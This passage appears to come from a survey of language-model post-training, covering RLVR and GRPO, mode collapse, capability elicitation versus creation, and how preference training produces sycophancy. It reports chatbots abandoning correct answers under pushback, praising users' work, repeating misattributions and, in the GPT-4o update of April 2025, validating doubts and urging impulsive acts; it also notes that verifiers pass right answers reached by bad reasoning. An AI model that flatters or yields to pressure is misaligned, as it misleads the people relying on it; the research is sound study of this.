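Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the chatbot's answer. The program might compare a final number with the known solution, run tests on code, or count whether an essay has the requested number of paragraphs. The chatbot can't earn reward by flattering human raters, because none are involved. But the program checks only what the programmer wrote it to check, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning usually passes.

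Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this stage. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. In the account given by *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), the adjusted score is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. The group average replaces the extra network in PPO. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In RLVR, the model therefore learns most from problems that it sometimes solves.

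The largest Tülu 3 model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, and Lambert and colleagues tested it after each.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers: win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

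DPO greatly improved the model's chat answers but slightly worsened its mathematics. RLVR more than reversed that decline. Gains in mathematics and in following precise instructions were expected, because RLVR rewarded both. Factual recall hardly changed at either stage. These results come from a single model, but they fit the idea that the two methods mostly change how likely the model is to give answers it could already give.

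### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a model that has finished training, can represent any distribution, and has a fixed penalty pulling it towards a fixed starting point. Real training often meets none of these conditions.

Some developers drop the KL penalty, which means setting β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are just 0 or 1, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers as β shrinks towards zero, with the ratios between those answers unchanged. At exactly zero, every mixture of correct answers scores the same. Under the lenient grader above, a model that always said B would score as well as one that kept A and B at two to one. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still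 think the formula is a reasonable approximation, because training begins at the starting model and rarely runs to convergence, so the result tends to stay close to it.

Other developers move the anchor during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically replaces the anchor, π₀, with the current model. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same result as one round at 0.25, and the strict grader would bring A to 99% instead of 92%. In the experiments, however, moving the anchor worked better than lowering β on a matching schedule, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

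The rule that fails most visibly is that equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the model's correct answers became concentrated on fewer solutions. They attribute this to a feedback loop. A solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, so it receives more reinforcement and is then sampled even more often. A rare solution may stop being sampled, and then it receives no reinforcement.

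Dymetman identifies another cause, which would operate even with unlimited sampling. A network usually cannot match the ideal distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. In his toy case with three correct outputs, one approximation almost preserves their original ratios and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output and is right 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its extra KL penalty.

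### Controlled experiments on the starting model, the reward and the prompts

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the ingredients of RLVR one at a time. Their simplest task was to produce one exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. They applied RLVR to three versions of each model: the unaltered one, a "primed" one that SFT had made more likely to produce the quotation, and a "suppressed" one trained to avoid it. The reward was sparse, meaning an output without the full quotation earned nothing. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

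| Model | Unaltered: before | After | Primed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every suppressed model began and ended at 0%. The largest model in the table also stayed at 0% in its unaltered form, because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. The two small unaltered models started above zero, and with a small enough β the formula would raise even 0.31% to near certainty. But a model that succeeds once in 300 attempts rarely earns a reward for the training algorithm to learn from, so in practice a low probability can act much like zero.

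Clay and colleagues then tried a dense reward, which gave partial credit based on how few single-character edits it would take to turn the output into the quotation. The unaltered Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. But the primed version of the model did worse than under the sparse reward, probably because near misses already earned a high reward.

A repeat of the experiment used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, initially found it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a sparse reward raised this to 10.2%. Training with a dense reward, for which another language model checked five steps of the solution, raised it to 92.2%. Some of the solutions combined steps differently from the solution used for priming.

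Clay and colleagues' data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. The models that succeeded started at 0.48% and 3.9%, while those that started at 0% stayed there even with dense rewards. On the competition problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without the right answer, so the model had apparently learned everything except the last step. The whole experiment also used one problem for both training and testing, and its reward was built from knowledge of the solution, which developers seldom have for problems they want solved.

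The last experiments varied the prompts and gave each answer a random reward between 0 and 1, regardless of its content. The model changed a great deal, although the formula predicts no change when every answer has the same expected reward. With 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics, as in an earlier study of such "spurious rewards". With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

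OLMo 3, trained further after its SFT stage, did not improve with either set of prompts. Training on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its school arithmetic score from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed after about 400 steps, and the model's output became far more random.

Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to chance reinforcement, in which likely answers collect more of the random reward because they come up more often. When training repeats a few prompts, this strengthens the answers the model already favoured, which helps if those answers are right. Across a broad set of prompts, the random reward reinforces almost any behaviour and gradually erases what the model had learned. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo, whose arithmetic was mostly right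 before training and should therefore have improved. The two sets of prompts differed in size and repetition as well as breadth, so the experiment cannot separate those effects. It does show that a higher test score after reinforcement learning does not prove that the reward taught the model anything.

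## What training on human approval favours

A rater who compares two answers records a choice but not the reason for it. The chosen answer may be correct and useful to the person who asked. It may only look good, because fluent prose, neat headings and a confident tone are quicker to spot than a wrong date. Or it may please the user by agreeing with them or praising something they made. The rater's reason hardly matters when one answer has all of these merits, as often happens, but it becomes important when the merits are split between the two answers.

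The reward model learns only from raters' choices, so it rewards any feature that chosen answers tend to share. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 56% of cases. Under Bradley-Terry, that is a reward gap of 0.24. With β = 0.1, the optimum of reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.4), or about 11, so a model that used to agree 20% of the time now agrees 74% of the time. Gaps for different features add up, so if the user is wrong and raters also favour the truthful answer by 56 to 44, the two gaps cancel and the model stays at 20%.

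In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons between answers from the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that raised it most, and truthfulness also raised it.

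### Sycophancy, politeness and changing one's mind

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. The paper measures it as the share of answers that agree with the user on prompts where the user's stance is false. Mistakes the model would have made anyway don't count.

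Politeness is about how an answer is phrased. A chatbot can be kind or curt whether it endorses a business plan or warns someone that the plan will lose money.

Whether a model should change its answer when a user objects can be hard to judge, because an objection is sometimes evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model's answer has a 95% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the answer still has an 86% chance of being right. The model should keep its answer but be a little less sure of it, unless the user also gives an argument or a source. A useful test of whether the model is just giving in to pressure is whether it would have changed its answer as readily for a user who pushed in the opposite direction.

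Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The assistants also gave more praise to arguments and poems that users said they liked or had written. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the real author.

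All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests cannot show that the feedback caused their sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' misattributions. It already showed both forms of sycophancy when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute.

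In their last experiment, they collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write 4,096 replies endorsing each one, keeping the reply that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, so the false replies did not flatter them and probably won them over by being persuasive.

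### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

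OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This explanation is plausible, but it does not include measurements of how much each change contributed.

The update passed its checks for much the same reason. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

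In ordinary preference collection, a contractor often judges answers to somebody else's prompt, but the thumbs data came from users rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has tested the conjecture on the GPT-4o data.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

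Shapira and colleagues also work out when preference training increases sycophancy. Take a prompt with a false stance, and let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its corrections. At the optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

Agreement therefore grows when m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks when m₁ is smaller. If the starting model almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training usually changes little. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make m₁ larger than m₀, even if corrections score better on average.

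The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with light optimisation, its direction depends on the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged across pairs, rather than on which type of answer gets the most votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerous nonsense. They favour agreement in 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so training would slightly reduce agreement.

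To test how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief or an unsupported challenge to factual questions, then had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

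They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the increase, which is to subtract a fixed amount from any answer that endorses a false stance. In the 56% example, that amount is 0.24, equal to the gap. They did not train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply what they believe.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the question "which response is better?" inevitably mixes agreement with quality, so no amount of preference data can remove the problem. But preference datasets are less uniform than this argument suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The figures below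 are the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more validating than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

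Much of the apparent preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, has the largest gap on invalid moral claims, as the conjecture about self-rating predicts. Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values with raters from five countries, has almost no gap. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend a good deal on how developers collect preferences. A reward model could still learn from justified agreement to favour agreement in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on these datasets.

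Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge followed written rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average when the rubric emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the result suggests that replacing human raters would not by itself remove the pressure towards sycophancy.

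On 3,298 prompts written to elicit sycophancy, 14 finished chatbots agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.2% to 47.9%. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since succeeded by later models. Rates were highest when the user seemed closed to disagreement, averaging 34%, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might, raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these rates are of little use for estimating sycophancy in everyday use, but the lowest of them show that a model can go through post-training without becoming very sycophantic.

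### Correcting common misconceptions

Preference training can also make a chatbot more accurate than the text it learned from. A base model tends to repeat a mistake about as often as its training text does, but raters compare what two answers claim, regardless of how often each claim appears online. If a base model repeats a misconception 70% of the time and raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, the optimally trained model at β = 0.1 repeats the misconception about 4% of the time.

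The experiments on sycophancy support this. Corrections scored higher than agreement on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and optimisation then made the answers more truthful. Sharma and colleagues found the same when they instructed a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick its best answers. Chen, Perin and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more truthful than the base version, though the chat version had been through SFT as well as RLHF.

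The size of this effect depends on what the raters know. When choosing from 4,096 candidate answers about the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have picked a sycophantic answer from the same candidates about 25% of the time. Preference training therefore helps most with errors that are common on the web but easy for a rater to recognise, and least where refuting a false answer takes expertise.

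### The loss of variety

Training on human approval also tends to narrow a chatbot's answers to a few similar ones, which researchers call mode collapse. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, once after SFT and once after RLHF. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike.

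RLHF also had advantages. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated its summaries above the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the model had not trained on. RLHF also did much better than SFT on instructions with several steps, another unfamiliar task. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the two methods on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. On summaries, a stronger KL penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but it reduced variety further.

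Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. If the reward is the answer's true quality q plus α times its log-probability under the starting model, the optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(q(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution much as a low temperature does. Suppose people judge three plots for a story equally good, and the model initially gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability of the most likely plot rises to 66% with γ = 2 and to 92% with γ = 5.

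Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. They checked whether the more typical answer got the higher score for helpfulness. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. The result is statistically strong, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and typical text may really be clearer. The test also used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimate of α does not translate into a value for γ.

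Raters' taste also cannot be the whole cause of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two-thirds of the loss came before the model had seen any preference data. SFT does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model's output either more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data.

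Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat template markers narrow a model's answers to open-ended prompts, even at a high temperature. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, points to another cause, the way reinforcement learning changes the weights. A network's internal representations of different texts are often similar, so an update that rewards a token in one context tends to raise that token's probability in others too, and the model grows more confident in what it was already likely to write. This adds to the feedback loop in which a solution with a small early lead keeps being reinforced.

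Whether less variety is a fault depends on the prompt. A model asked for the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris, since naming any other city would be wrong. The base model's higher score for variety is not necessarily better, because a model that wanders off the subject also scores well.

A request for a short story has thousands of good answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked repeatedly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three examples they print open with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. In each, her side of the bed is cold and she has left behind a man called Liam. They then used a method they call verbalized sampling, which meant asking for five stories at once, each with its probability. The results included stories about a friend who emailed to say he was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out,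 and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, this prompt raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With the Tülu model, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, meaning that much of what seemed lost was still there. The gain may not come mainly from the stated probabilities, however. When people rated how different two jokes were on a four-point scale, the average was 1.83 for jokes requested singly, 2.93 for jokes from a plain list of five and 3.01 for jokes from a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once.

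Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including selecting preference data to keep good but rare answers. Ordinary raters have little reason to reward variety, because each comparison shows only two answers to one prompt. Someone who asks for a single story may be happy with a character named Elara, and would notice the repetition only by reading the stories the model wrote for other people.

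## New abilities or better use of old ones

RLVR can nearly double a model's score on hard mathematics problems, but it is hard to tell whether the model has learned to do something new or now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, models that never produced the right output before training never learned to produce it, which suggests that training makes better use of old abilities. Other experiments suggest that it can add new ones, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability.

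### Eliciting, sharpening and creating

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's abilities by what it can produce in practice, with limited sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour the model could already produce within those limits more reliable, and creates one if it lets the model produce behaviour within them that it couldn't before. The limits are needed because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in a strict sense every base model can already write every proof, and no training could add an ability.

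Sharpening is narrower than elicitation. It moves probability towards outputs to which the model already gave high probability, without any outside information about which are right. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 10%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, a simple form of sharpening, raises the common wrong answer to 78% and cuts the right one to 20%. Starting from the same base model, a reward of 1 for the right answer, with β = 0.5, raises the right answer to 76%. Neither change creates an ability, because the model could already give the right answer, but only the reward depends on which answer is correct.

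Researchers can tell elicitation from creation by sampling the base model many times on problems that the trained model solves. Training has elicited the ability if correct solutions turn up, and created it if none appears in any feasible number of samples. To test for sharpening, researchers can check whether a method that uses only the base model's own probabilities gets the same gain.

### Counting successes over many tries

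The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 99.4% in 100. With a 0.01% success rate, the chance is 1% in 100 tries, and reaching a 50% chance takes about 7,000 tries.

A test score averages pass@k over many problems, so which of two models scores higher can change as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. On a single try, the trained model scores 40% and the base model 5%. Over 100 tries, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 99.4%. Someone who asks only once should still prefer the trained model. Even with 100 tries, the base model's higher score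 may not help a user, because pass@k counts a success even if nobody could pick out the one right answer among the 100.

### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a reversal in real models. The study compared base models, mostly Qwen 2.5 versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better with a single sample, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In one training run, the single-sample score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 samples fell.

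Luck could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed the same reversal.

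They also checked that pass@k can detect when a model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model however many samples each was given. SFT on these solutions had apparently added abilities that RLVR had not. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still scored well above their starting models at 16 samples, but that is too few to rule out the starting models overtaking them with more.

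If RLVR mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should bring much the same gain. Karan and Du (2025) tried this without training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each whole answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the base model's distribution and α is greater than 1.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can give one answer that opens with "First", with a probability of 40%, or three that open with "Let", with 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each whole answer. "First" gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and "Let" gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so power sampling favours "First". The equivalent temperature, 0.5, squares the total probability of each opening, which favours "Let" by 0.36 to 0.16. Power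 sampling thus favours an opening that leads to one strong answer over an opening that leads to several weak ones.

Nobody can compute p(y)^α for every possible answer, so the program approximates the result. It writes part of an answer, picks a position at random, rewrites everything after it, and then chooses between the old and new versions by a rule that favours the more probable one. It repeats this many times. With this method, Karan and Du got scores close to GRPO's on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and better scores on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The answers also stayed more varied than after GRPO. The method is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

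### The case against

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared sharpening and rewards in the same training set-up. They rewarded one copy of a model for right answers and another for answers to which the starting model gave a high probability, whether or not they were right. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and on HMMT 2025, a harder competition.

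| Method | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 16 tries | HMMT, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5% | 45.6% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling (α = 4), no training | 27.6% | 52.2% | 6.9% |
| Reward for probable answers, end of training | 12.0% | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| Reward for probable answers, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% | 13.6% |
| Reward for right answers, end of training | 40.9% | 66.7% | 16.6% |

Sharpening collapsed because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the most probable answers tend to be short. The model's reward kept rising while its answers got shorter and its accuracy fell. When Mittal and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on answers of fixed length, most of the collapse disappeared, but rewarding correct answers still worked better.

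This is good evidence that the reward matters. Still, the best checkpoint from sharpening improved single-try accuracy on AIME about half as much as the reward did. On easier problems, power sampling almost matched the reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 65.8% on MATH500 with power sampling and 66.9% after training with the reward for right answers. The experiment also doesn't rule out elicitation, because a reward can make right answers more frequent when the starting model gave them only rarely. All the starting models had already been post-trained, and 16 tries are too few to show which problems they could solve.

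A second objection concerns the meaning of "reach". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their standard, a correct solution within 128 or 1,024 samples, is much more demanding, since hitting one particular ten-token sequence at random from a vocabulary of 131,000 would take about 10^51 tries. But an ability that appears once in 1,000 tries is still absent for most purposes. It is useful to a programmer whose tests can pick out the one success, but nearly useless to someone who asks a medical question once.

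Studies that train models only briefly may also miss new abilities. Mittal and colleagues trained for 500 or 1,000 steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new kinds of reasoning in their own runs. But they cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as a sign that new kinds may emerge when reinforcement learning continues on hard problems.

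Nearly all the open experiments also use models far smaller than today's frontier systems, which have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These systems cannot have recalled the proofs, because nobody had written them before, but their base models might still have been able to produce them. Testing this would require sampling a base model many times on the same problem, which outsiders cannot do unless the developer releases it.

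### Dividing up the gain

A single improvement can come partly from eliciting abilities the model already had and partly from creating new ones. Li and Liu offer a way to separate the two, based on the optimum of reward minus the KL penalty, which they describe using the physics concept of free energy. They report no experiments, but they specify which evidence would support each claim.

Some behaviour already appears in ordinary sampling from the base model, and training only makes it more consistent. Other behaviour is in the tail of the distribution and appears once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Even so, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, training can make a right answer overtake a wrong one that was up to 22,000 times more likely at the start. A large jump in a test score is therefore poor evidence of a new ability. To show that the gain came from the tail, researchers need to find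 the behaviour by drawing more samples from the base model.

Some tasks need a long run of unlikely steps, so a model may never produce a complete solution in any realistic number of samples. Li and Liu argue that learning such tasks takes something besides a reward for the final answer, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in information. If these also fail, the model needs new data or a different design. Their account fits the distillation result, since DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave the smaller model examples that it would seldom or never have written itself.

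The boundary can still blur, because better reliability on small steps can put a large task within reach. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. By the practical definition, completing the whole task is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

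Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a controlled test of what reinforcement learning improves. They invented a form of arithmetic with 11 symbols whose meanings changed from problem to problem, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model could not rely on sums it had already learned. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting value, which is easiest by working backwards. The researchers used SFT to teach copies of the model one strategy or both, on problems of 2 to 5 steps, and then trained the copies with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on new problems of 6 to 9 steps.

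| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 2 to 5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 6 to 9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

At first, a model that knew both strategies chose between them more or less at random. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to match the strategy to the problem. It also got better at carrying out the strategies, but more slowly and only when it trained on harder problems. With reinforcement learning, the backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suited its strategy, but it never learned the other strategy and stayed near 12% on the remaining problems.

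Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the gain to choosing the right strategy, but their figures suggest a more even split. A model that always chose the suitable strategy and carried it out as well as the single-strategy models did after SFT would score about 70%. Roughly half of the rise from 47.0% to 95.7% would then come from better execution.

They also tested whether a model could learn to chain problems together, with each answer feeding into the next. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five problems if the SFT data had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve the separate parts. This conflicts with a 2025 result from Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. How much prior exposure a model needs may depend on the task.

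In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens accounted for the gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They ran the base and trained models together to write each answer. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

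| How the answer was written | 1 try | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token where the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token where the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", the word that opened the trained model's answers, recovered 35% of the gain. This part is clearly elicitation, since the base model wrote everything after that word. Later choices contributed more but were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a result, but inserting the word into the base model's answers by rule more than halved its score. In the successful mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times,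 about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

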